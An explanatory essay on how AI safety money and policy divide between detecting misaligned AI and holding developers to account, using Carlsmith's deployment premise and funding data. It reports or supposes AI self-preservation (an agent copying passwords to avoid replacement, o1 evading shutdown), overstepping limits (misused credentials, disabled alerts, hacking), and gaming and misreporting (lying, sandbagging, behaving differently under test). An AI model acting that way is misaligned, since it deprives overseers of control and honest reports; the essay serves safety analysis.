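# How AI safety money and policy are divided between detecting dangerous AI and holding developers to account

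## Three ways a misaligned AI could come to be deployed

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm. One of its main concerns is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in ways that could cause such harm. Developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models and decide on their release.

A misaligned AI can usually do little in a laboratory, but it becomes more dangerous when deployment gives it real influence over the world. A company might deploy one because its managers don't know it is misaligned, because they saw warning signs and explained them away, or because they understood the risk and took it. Foundations, researchers and governments working on AI safety can spend their effort on finding dangerous systems or on holding developers to account for what they do about them. The right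 balance depends a good deal on how a misaligned AI would come to be deployed.

### What "misaligned" means

Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI trades shares for its owner and loses money because it misjudged a price, it has failed, but it was trying to do what its designers wanted, so this is not misalignment. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

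Developers can give an AI the wrong objective without meaning to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another case, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys for their own sake. When it had plenty of keys, it ignored the chests.

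Most misalignment would be only a nuisance, but Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking. An AI that plans ahead would get further with almost any goal if it had more money and computing power, and if nobody could switch it off. A capable system with a wrong goal therefore has a reason to seek these advantages against its designers' wishes, and to hide that it is doing so.

Thorstad accepts that some wrong goals may arise and escape detection, but he doubts that anyone has shown they would be bad enough to make an AI disempower humanity. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving the right moral reasons. This is fair evidence against the picture of AI as a crudely literal machine, but much weaker evidence against a system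 that understands what people want to hear, since that system would give the same answer. A system can also do serious harm while falling far short of ending human control, so Thorstad's objection leaves open the question of why anyone would deploy it.

### The deployment premise

Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

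| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy" | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
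| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he has always described the figures as unstable.

The third claim is about deployment, and it needs an argument because companies have reasons not to release unsafe AI. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would stop flying. Few people would buy a robot that kills the family cat. Unsafe products can also be expensive for the companies that make them, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing $20 billion in direct costs. He therefore does not expect companies to release systems that misbehave openly. He worries about systems that perform very well in testing and would go wrong only in conditions that the testers did not reproduce.

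His analogy is a species of genetically engineered chimpanzees that are smarter than people and will design vaccines and win elections for whoever sets up the right rewards. Even people who suspected that the chimpanzees might one day seize power would find it hard not to use them during a pandemic, or when a rival was already using them.

Carlsmith breaks the decision into two parts: what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment, and what they stand to gain or lose if it is aligned and if it is not. He draws this as a diagram, but a line of algebra makes it easier to use. Let *p* be the probability that managers put on the system being misaligned. Let *A* be what release is worth to them if it is aligned, *M* what release is worth if it is misaligned, and *N* the value of the best alternative, such as another round of tests. They release when

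(1 − *p*)*A* + *pM* > *N*

which, as long as *A* is larger than *M*, comes to

*p* < (*A* − *N*) / (*A* − *M*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing an aligned system is worth *A* = 100 to the company, releasing a misaligned one is worth *M* = −400, and waiting is worth *N* = 60. The managers release if they think the chance of misalignment is below 8%. If a rival then announces a similar product and waiting becomes worth only 10, the threshold rises to 18%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. The threshold is also too high if the company bears only part of the harm. If a misaligned release would do 4,000 of harm to the world and the company bears only a tenth of that, the threshold with no rival should have been about 1%. And if a misaligned system would still earn more than waiting, at least for a while, the managers release it however likely they think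 misalignment is. Carlsmith allows for this last case and adds that real managers need not calculate anything.

He is also cautious about how widely such models apply. Drug companies race each other without abandoning safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability hold them to a minimum standard. In the algebra, those forces lower *M*.

The number of companies matters too. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer of the report noted that as more groups decide independently, one of them is more likely to misjudge the risk or have extreme preferences. If each of ten groups independently had a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. The reviewer already knew many of the report's points from earlier drafts or conversations with Carlsmith, and the section on why people might use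 systems they know to be misaligned changed their views most.

### The three routes

Carlsmith's discussion contains several reasons for a bad release without sorting them. They fall into three routes:

- Undetected route: those who decide do not know that the system is misaligned, and they deploy it.
- Discounted route: evidence of danger exists, but those who decide disbelieve it, explain it away or underrate it, and they deploy the system.
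- Accepted route: those who decide believe that the danger is real and deploy anyway, for profit, advantage or expected benefit.

In terms of the inequality, *p* is low on the undetected route because nobody has had reason to raise it. On the discounted route, *p* stays low despite evidence that should have raised it. On the accepted route, the managers' *p* is substantial, but they have set their threshold even higher.

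All of this assumes that the system is misaligned. A manager who dismisses a false alarm has not taken the discounted route. Often nobody will know whether an alarm was false until the system has been in use for some time.

On the accepted route, designers release a system even though they think it is likely to grab power, so it is unclear whether the power-grab is still "unintended". Carlsmith decided to count it as unintended, though not as unforeseen, and admitted that the choice was not especially principled. The choice is still sensible, because otherwise a misaligned system would count as aligned merely because its developer expected it to grab power.

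He gave his 40% to the deployment premise as a whole and did not divide it by route. People still disagree about which route is most likely. Readers sometimes assume he favored one. *Why we can't align AI until we align ourselves*, an essay responding to a later, shorter version of his argument, says he sees the primary danger in racing and incentives rather than technical failure. But the 2021 report's argument relies as much on weak tests and systems that deceive their testers as on competition.

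### One release, run three ways

Suppose a developer is two weeks from launching an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, to run software projects for corporate customers. When the agent learns that its operators plan to replace it, it copies their passwords to a place where it can use them to regain access.

In one version of the story, the testers put the agent through 400 trial projects and see nothing wrong, so the managers launch it. Perhaps no trial mentioned a replacement, or perhaps the agent behaved well because the trials looked like tests. This undetected route is already plausible with current systems. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned that reliable testing before deployment has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real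 use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

In the discounted route, the testers catch the agent copying passwords in nine of the 400 trials. The managers read the nine transcripts. In each, the testers had told the agent to finish its project at any cost, and the replacement notice was clumsily worded. The managers decide that the agent was playing a part in a story the testers had written. They discount the result as an artefact of the test and launch on time.

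In tests of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, the model tried to evade oversight and then lied about it. One reassuring explanation was that the model was only role-playing. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down, and lied about it* quotes Apollo, the outside evaluator, replying that a model playing an evil AI could still do real harm once deployed. This is a good reply, but it does not show how often the behaviour would occur outside the test.

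In the last version, the accepted route, the managers read the same nine transcripts and agree with the testers. The chief executive says the flaw is real and retraining would take three months. But a competitor launches a similar agent on Monday, and customers who leave will go to a product that is probably no safer, so the managers add some monitoring and launch their agent.

### Why the line is hard to draw from outside

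An outsider who compared the discounted release with the accepted one would find the same nine results and the same launch date. The outsider could infer only that the managers' estimate of the risk was below the limit they had set, without learning either number. A company that put the risk at 2% and would tolerate 5% makes the same decision as one that put it at 30% and would tolerate 40%. The second company has a strong reason to describe itself as the first, since "we judged the result to be an artefact" looks much better on record than "we judged it to be worth it".

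The managers may not be sure which they are doing. They stand to lose a great deal from a delay, so they have a motive to believe the artefact explanation, and they may sincerely come to believe it. The inequality treats beliefs and stakes as separate, but in motivated disbelief the stakes influence the belief. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and consensus began to form in the 1980s, but some of those in a position to do harm still deny or minimise the problem, and it is not obvious how many of them are lying.

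People within a company may also disagree. Carlsmith treats the decision-makers as unified, for simplicity. In the invented company, the head of testing may think the flaw is real, the head of product may think it is an artefact, and the chief executive may never have opened the transcripts. The definitions depend on the views of the people who decide, so if the chief executive sides with the head of product, the release is a discounted one whatever the testers think. But if a board of seven votes unanimously to launch, four members because they doubt the result and three because they fear the rival, no single label fits the vote.

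One release can also combine routes in other ways. Managers who suspect a problem may cut testing from six weeks to two to avoid confirming it. Their release counts as undetected, but they missed the flaw because they were willing to take the risk. Or engineers may respond to the nine bad trials by penalising the agent for copying passwords, then run the 400 trials again and get a clean result. Carlsmith warns that a penalty for lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies its trainers would catch. If something similar has happened here, the managers underrated the first warning and now cannot see the flaw. Routes can also combine across companies, as when one developer launches because it disbelieves its test results and a rival that believes its own results launches anyway to keep up.

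### Finding danger and answering for it

Researchers mainly use evaluations and interpretability to find out whether an AI system is dangerous. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. For instance, testers might give a model a hacking task inside a sealed network and record whether it succeeds, or give it an opportunity to cheat and record whether it does. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. It might expose a bad objective in a system that behaves well whenever anyone is watching, but Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

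Detection work is mainly evaluations and interpretability. Accountability work changes what happens once people know, or should know, of a danger. It includes duties to stop, liability, sanctions, and giving outsiders the power to refuse a release. Some projects do a little of both.

The effort comes from three main sources. Foundations and individual donors make grants, often to small non-profits. Researchers at companies and universities choose what to study and publish, and those at companies work for the firms whose releases are in question. Governments pay for research and testing, and only they can write a duty to stop into law.

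## Which safety work addresses which route

A safety project can help on one route and have no effect on another. At the invented company, better trial projects might have prevented the release where the danger went undetected, but not the one where managers accepted the danger, because those managers already believed the testers.

One way to sort safety work is to ask whether it would still change what happens if the developer already knew its system was dangerous. If not, it is detection work. For example, a new evaluation that catches an agent copying passwords adds nothing for managers who already know about the copying. A law against launching such an agent still matters to them, and so does the prospect of a large fine.

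Some work passes this test without being accountability work. A better way of retraining the agent, for example, would let managers who know about the flaw repair it sooner, but it would not oblige them to repair it. Work that passes the test is accountability work if it also changes what the developer may do, or what the developer stands to gain or lose. Work that only changes the AI system belongs to neither class.

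*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws a similar line. It sorts the remedies that researchers propose for AI's harms into classes that include "Monitoring, Detection, and Evaluation" and "Governance, Accountability and Compliance". But the classes are based on subject matter, so a paper on how to document test results could count as governance even if it would make no difference to a developer that knew its system was dangerous.

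### Four duties

Most rules that could bind a developer can be reduced to four duties: find out whether a system is dangerous, tell others, stop if it is, and pay if it does harm. Each duty affects a different part of the managers' decision. Finding out whether a system is dangerous changes *p*, the probability they put on misalignment. Having to pay for harm lowers *M*, the value to them of releasing a misaligned system. A duty to stop rules out release whatever they believe. Telling others may lead customers to refuse to buy, regulators to open an inquiry, or employees to resign.

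| Duty | Undetected route | Discounted route | Accepted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Can close the route, as far as the tests work | Adds evidence, which managers may explain away too | No effect |
| Tell | Lets outsiders spot gaps in the testing | Lets people with no stake in the launch judge the evidence | Exposes the choice, and may make it costly |
| Stop | Works only if missing evidence is enough to trigger it | Works if someone fixed the trigger in advance | Blocks the release |
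| Pay | Gives a reason to look, if ignorance is no defence | Gives a reason to take warnings seriously | Raises the price of the gamble |

All of this assumes that somebody enforces the duties. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that accountability for AI needs "clear governing structures that are enforced". Many developers publish their own safety framework, a policy on which test results call for which safeguards or delays. A framework may require the company to stop, but the company can rewrite it, so it is a weak obstacle on the accepted route.

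### What an evaluation can establish

The duty to find out is only as useful as the available tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a server during a test has that skill, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have found how to bring it out.

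For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common kind in CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone relying on the first result would have greatly underestimated the model.

An agent can pass every trial of a well-designed test and still fail in use. At the usual 95% confidence, the invented agent's 400 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 0.75%. If a company ran 10,000 such projects a day, up to 75 of them could still fail. These figures hold only if real projects resemble the trials.

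Misalignment makes this harder. To assess the risk of human misuse, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at getting the most out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that to assess the risk from the model itself, testers would have to draw out everything it could do on its own, and it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They also discuss honeypots, tests that give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. A model that tries to do harm in such a test has shown that it is misaligned, but one that doesn't may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

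*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that no behavioural test can detect exact sandbagging, in which a system perfectly imitates a weaker one. Real systems may imitate less perfectly, and the paper discusses published experiments in which adding random noise to a model's internal numbers exposed sandbagging. Testers may still catch many real cases, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that behavioural tests will catch them all.

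Developers nonetheless use a model's failure on tests as evidence of safety. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini fell short in tests.

Outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the tasks in the tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous skills in real use. The reviewers also doubted that harm requires stealth. In 2012, for example, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight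 Capital, with no concealment involved, sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They thought exact figures too subjective to report, but an invented example shows why test results may support a claim only weakly. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and a model without the skill would fail their test 95% of the time. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers their estimate from 20% to about 1%. If it would fail 70% of the time, because it holds back or they test it badly, a failure lowers their estimate only to about 16%.

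Models also notice tests, but they don't always behave better in them. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

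Another model behaved better when told it was being tested, as people had feared. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting where it could cheat at its task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hsu and Arnesen's matching of tests to real work was also approximate.

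Given these two results, a developer cannot assume that its tests are too lenient, or too harsh, and correct for it. It is also hard to measure how often models notice that they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

Tests are still informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help to rank models even though it misjudged how often each would misbehave. OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These findings are solid because they show that bad behaviour is present.

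### Why interpretability is not yet a dependable check

Interpretability seems to offer a way around the problem, because a deceptive model's internal computation should be harder to disguise than the text it produces. Researchers have therefore tried to build deception detectors that read a model's internal activity.

To trust a deception detector, researchers would need to test it on examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough of these. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing something similar. A model that researchers instruct to play a liar may just be acting. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier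 answer may be sincere. A detector could score very well on examples like these by learning to recognise acting or reflexes, and then miss a model that was lying to get deployed.

The three, all at Google DeepMind, also looked at workarounds, such as using the reasoning a model writes before it answers to label examples. They think these are useful but probably not enough alone.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only converse with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue, and needed no access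 to the tested model's internals.

Interpretability tools did less well. On one group of easier models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A tool that altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest cut the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%. These results were partly due to the investigator, which sometimes ignored a useful tool or misread its output, and a stronger investigator might do better. The models' secrets were also artificial, and a flaw that arose by accident in training could be harder or easier to find.

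*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than 25 interpretability researchers, concludes that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals. Single units inside a model often respond to several unrelated things, so there is no obvious part to label as deception. *What Lies Beyond Perception* adds that, in principle, a clean reading cannot show which of two internal states a model is in if the detector gives the same reading for both.

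An unreliable detector can still be useful because its mistakes will probably differ from those of behavioural tests. A model that passes both is therefore more likely to be safe than one that passes only one. Using both makes the undetected route less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### The hard cases

Some policies combine detection with accountability, and their parts are best classified separately. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators should halt AI development if evaluations show unacceptable danger. The evaluation is detection and the halt is accountability, so a foundation that pays for writing the evaluation has funded only detection.

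They would also halt development if a developer could not justify the assumptions behind its tests, for instance that its testers had drawn out all the model's abilities. This would address the undetected route, since the developer would have to stop even if nobody had found anything wrong. But Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict regulator might have to halt most work on the most capable models.

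Publishing test results is harder to assign to a route. It can affect a developer that already knows about a danger, but only if someone outside reacts. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the safety document OpenAI published with two new models. OpenAI disclosed that both had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Hacking ability is not misalignment, and the safeguards may be good enough. But although OpenAI told the public about the danger, the decision to release the models remained its own.

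Outside reviewers could assess DeepMind's safety case because it had been published, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release Gemini. Compulsory publication is closer to accountability than voluntary publication, because a company that must publish cannot withhold its bad results. Disclosure is best counted as a separate category when tallying projects.

An outside audit can be detection or accountability work, depending on what happens if the auditor objects. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. That is detection work, and it can help on the discounted route because an auditor with no launch to protect has less reason to explain a warning away. An audit becomes accountability work if the auditor can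 block the release or must report to someone who can.

Incident reporting can likewise serve either detection or accountability. OpenAI voluntarily publishes some cases of misbehaviour, including one in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent also disabled security alerts. Publishing these cases is detection work because other developers can learn from them. The reports would support a duty to stop if a regulator received them and could order a system's withdrawal.

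Whistleblower protection is easier to classify. It is accountability work, because it is useful only once somebody inside the company knows about a problem. In the invented company, it would let the head of testing take the nine transcripts to a regulator without losing their job. It will not achieve much if the regulator has no power to act.

Alignment training tries to give a system the goals its developers intended. It fits neither class because it aims to remove the danger, not to detect it or hold anyone accountable for it. If it worked well, it would help on every route. Even managers on the accepted route might fix a flaw if doing so took three days instead of three months.

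Strict liability, which applies whether or not the developer knew of the danger, is accountability work that also encourages detection. The earlier figures were 100 for releasing an aligned system, −400 for releasing a misaligned one and 60 for waiting. If the managers put the chance of misalignment at 5%, they release without more tests, because releasing is worth 75 on average and waiting is worth 60. A perfect test would let them release an aligned system and hold back a misaligned one, which is worth 98 on average, so they would pay up to 23 for the test.

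Suppose strict liability makes a misaligned release worth −2,000. Releasing untested is then worth −5, so without the test a company would wait and get 60. The test is now worth up to 38. Other forms of liability may discourage testing, particularly if a company pays only for dangers it knew about.

### How sorting changes the count

These choices can greatly change any estimate of how much effort goes to detection. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used an OpenAI model to sort papers into eight clusters, and put "technical disclosures" under policy and governance. It describes another cluster, on reducing the "black box" nature of AI, as making systems "more understandable and accountable". Under the sorting test, most work of that kind would count as detection.

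A hypothetical funder supports 100 projects: 40 on evaluations and interpretability, 35 on alignment training, 15 on disclosure, and 10 on duties to stop or pay.

| How the projects are sorted | Detection | Accountability | Neither | Detection as a share of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training in neither class, disclosure as accountability | 40 | 25 | 35 | 62% |
| Alignment training in neither class, disclosure as detection | 55 | 10 | 35 | 85% |
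| Alignment training as detection, disclosure as accountability | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Both as detection | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |

Detection's share of the whole portfolio ranges from 40% to 90% across the rows, although the funder's spending is the same in each. The 10 projects on stopping and paying count as accountability in every row, so their share is the safest figure to compare between funders.

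## Where philanthropic grants go

Until about 2023, private donors made nearly all the grants for AI safety. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Two counts, one of Open Philanthropy's grants and one of the whole field's, sort grants by research topic, so their figures have to be regrouped to give some idea of how the money is divided between detection and accountability.

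### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

In October 2024 an independent analyst downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, kept those under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and excluded policy grants. The analyst then spent a few hours sorting the rest by topic, mostly from their titles, and warned that some would be in the wrong category.

Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of these technical grants so far in 2024, and about $19 million of that (68%) had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.) Interpretability, alignment and everything else shared the remaining $9 million. Grants for these other topics fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analyst projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. The analyst worried that the testing would show very well how dangerous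 systems emerge but would not stop anyone from building them or make anyone act.

The 68% figure is easy to over-interpret because most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's own review of 2024 also gives a lower share of about half, with roughly $25 million spent on benchmarks out of roughly $50 million in technical safety grants. That would leave about $25 million for other technical work, more than twice what the analyst projected.

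The two counts probably differ partly because the analyst stopped counting in October. The public database also generally left out money that Open Philanthropy directed for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of its funds across all causes that year. Using the larger figures, the fall since 2022 is closer to 60%, though this compares one person's categories with another's. The chief executive wrote in the same review that technical spending had been too slow.

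The technical grants were also only part of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the total for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 at $168 million. Field-building brings people into the field, for instance through fellowships and training courses. Benchmarks received 68% of the technical grants the analyst counted, but only about 11% to 15% of this larger total, depending on whose benchmark figure one uses.

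Much of the benchmark money went to measuring what AI agents can do rather than detecting misalignment. Governments and companies use some of the results to judge whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or start pandemics. This is detection work, but it mostly concerns dangerous skills and human misuse, so a developer could have excellent benchmarks of this kind and still not know what its system was trying to do.

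### The missing policy figure

The analyst removed policy grants before calculating the 68%, so readers cannot tell from that figure whether Open Philanthropy favoured detection over accountability. A funder that spent $19 million on evaluations would have the same 68% whether it spent nothing or $100 million on liability law.

Neither the analyst's write-up nor Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 gives a total for the policy grants. The review reports that the governance and policy team launched its first call for proposals and kept supporting work on national policy, companies' own rules and international coordination.

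The closest substitute for Open Philanthropy's 2024 policy grant total comes from the second count, a dataset of the field's history that another researcher compiled in mid-2026. It lists $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023. If Open Philanthropy's policy grants had also come to $18.4 million, evaluations would have made up about 41% of those grants and the technical grants the analyst counted, taken together. But the dataset's figure is for a different year and may include other funders.

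Governance grants also vary widely from year to year. The compiler reports a 46-fold rise from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, with figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022 but none for 2019. The climb would not be steady if 2019 were included, because in that year Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

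The total spent on policy grants would not show how much goes to holding developers to account, because the policy category can include work that is closer to detection. For example, Open Philanthropy's review describes Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress, under governance and policy, although Epoch's work is mostly measurement.

### A dataset of the whole field

The 2026 dataset covers events from 2005 to June 2026 and includes 79 itemised grants and programmes worth $763.6 million. The compiler assigned $326.1 million to field-building, $96.7 million to evaluations and about $1 million to interpretability. Taken at face value, donors seem to care most about training people, a good deal about testing models, and hardly at all about how models work internally.

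The evaluations total is less philanthropic than it looks.

| Source of the evaluations money | Amount ($ million) | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | Government budget over five years |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 | Government budget over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 | Government |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 | Government |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | Philanthropy |
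| AI Safety Fund | 9.2 | Industry-backed |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 | Philanthropy |

Governments account for about $76 million, or 79%, and some of that is budgeted for future years. Private philanthropy accounts for $11.5 million.

The last row is too low, because the October 2024 analysis implies about $19 million for evaluations in that year alone. Replacing the $1.5 million with that figure would raise the philanthropic part from $11.5 million to $29 million.

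The compiler put most of the British money under field-building. This was the £100 million (about $125 million) budget of the taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute, although testing models is a large part of the institute's work. Moving this entry to evaluations would cut field-building to about $201 million and raise evaluations to about $222 million, which would reverse the order of the field's two largest topics.

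The interpretability figure, by contrast, is too low, because money for the subject is often recorded under another label. A laboratory may pay for interpretability from a general grant, which the dataset does not count under that topic. The itemised entries for Open Philanthropy total $176.8 million, but its annual totals in the same dataset add up to $304.5 million, so much of its giving is missing from the topic counts. Investors have also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The compiler kept investments separate from grants, which is reasonable because investors want a return, but Goodfire raised about 50 times the amount the dataset lists for interpretability grants.

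Spending on accountability is even harder to identify. The compiler's governance category combines research institutes, law and international diplomacy. The dataset also gives only one total per year for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor discussed below, and the 2025 total covered 89 organisations. Finding out how much went to duties to stop or pay requires looking at the individual grants.

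### How much money there is in 2026

These older counts date from when the field was much smaller. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, twice the 2024 figure, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest for grant seekers, covers the other main donors. Its figures are rough, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another.

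| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |

Coefficient Giving made up about 74% of the table's 2025 column and would make up about 56% of the 2026 column, so its choices largely decide the balance between detection and accountability.

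The 2026 column contains a lot of guesswork. The bulletin's estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double the growth in Longview's reported total during the first half of the year. Expected money also does not always arrive. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022, and the 2026 dataset lists only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from before the fund's parent company collapsed that November.

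Subtraction doesn't give a reliable figure for Coefficient Giving's policy grants in 2025. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving that year, and Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million, which leaves $49 million. But the bulletin's total includes only the published grants of two funds, one of which covers other catastrophic risks. The $49 million could be mostly policy or mostly a difference in bookkeeping.

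### What Coefficient Giving funds now

Evaluations no longer dominate the technical grants that Coefficient Giving publicises. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It studies AI control, or how to limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, and a further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

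These four grants total about $308 million. Only Epoch's $68 million, or 22%, goes to an organisation that mainly measures AI. Redwood also does some detection. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Resolution aims to change the AI systems themselves, so it belongs to neither class, and the same will probably be true of the mathematics institute. None of the four grants is mainly for making developers stop or pay.

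Coefficient Giving picked these grants to illustrate its growing ambition, from a portfolio it describes as covering technical safety, security and field-building. Its policy grants would mostly be elsewhere, so the list doesn't show that it neglects accountability. The list is better evidence about the technical side, where the emphasis has moved from benchmarks towards alignment and control.

The change began with a call for technical proposals in early 2025. Open Philanthropy planned to give at least $40 million through it, equal to most of its 2024 spending on technical safety. Coefficient Giving has since closed the call. Its staff explain in a post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they wanted to spend more time seeking out people to fill gaps for which they had received no good applications. One of the gaps they list is specialised third-party auditors, who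 could add to either detection or accountability, depending on their powers.

On the policy side, Coefficient Giving ran a call for AI governance proposals with a deadline in January 2026. According to *Request for Proposals*, a notice advertising it, the call covered policy, law, international coordination, strategic analysis and technical AI governance, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A grant at the top of that range would total $4 million, and 40 of them would equal the grant to Resolution.

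Coefficient Giving's call covered detection work as well as accountability work. Granted AI, a search site for grants, lists model evaluations and technical standards under the call's first subject area, followed by regulation and the internal policies of AI companies as the next two. Coefficient Giving accepted proposals for research, training, general support and other projects, so an applicant could win money from a governance programme to design a better test.

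The early 2025 grants in Open Philanthropy's public grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, include $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $3.0 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They also include $70,000 to improve a mathematics benchmark and $18,548 for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities.

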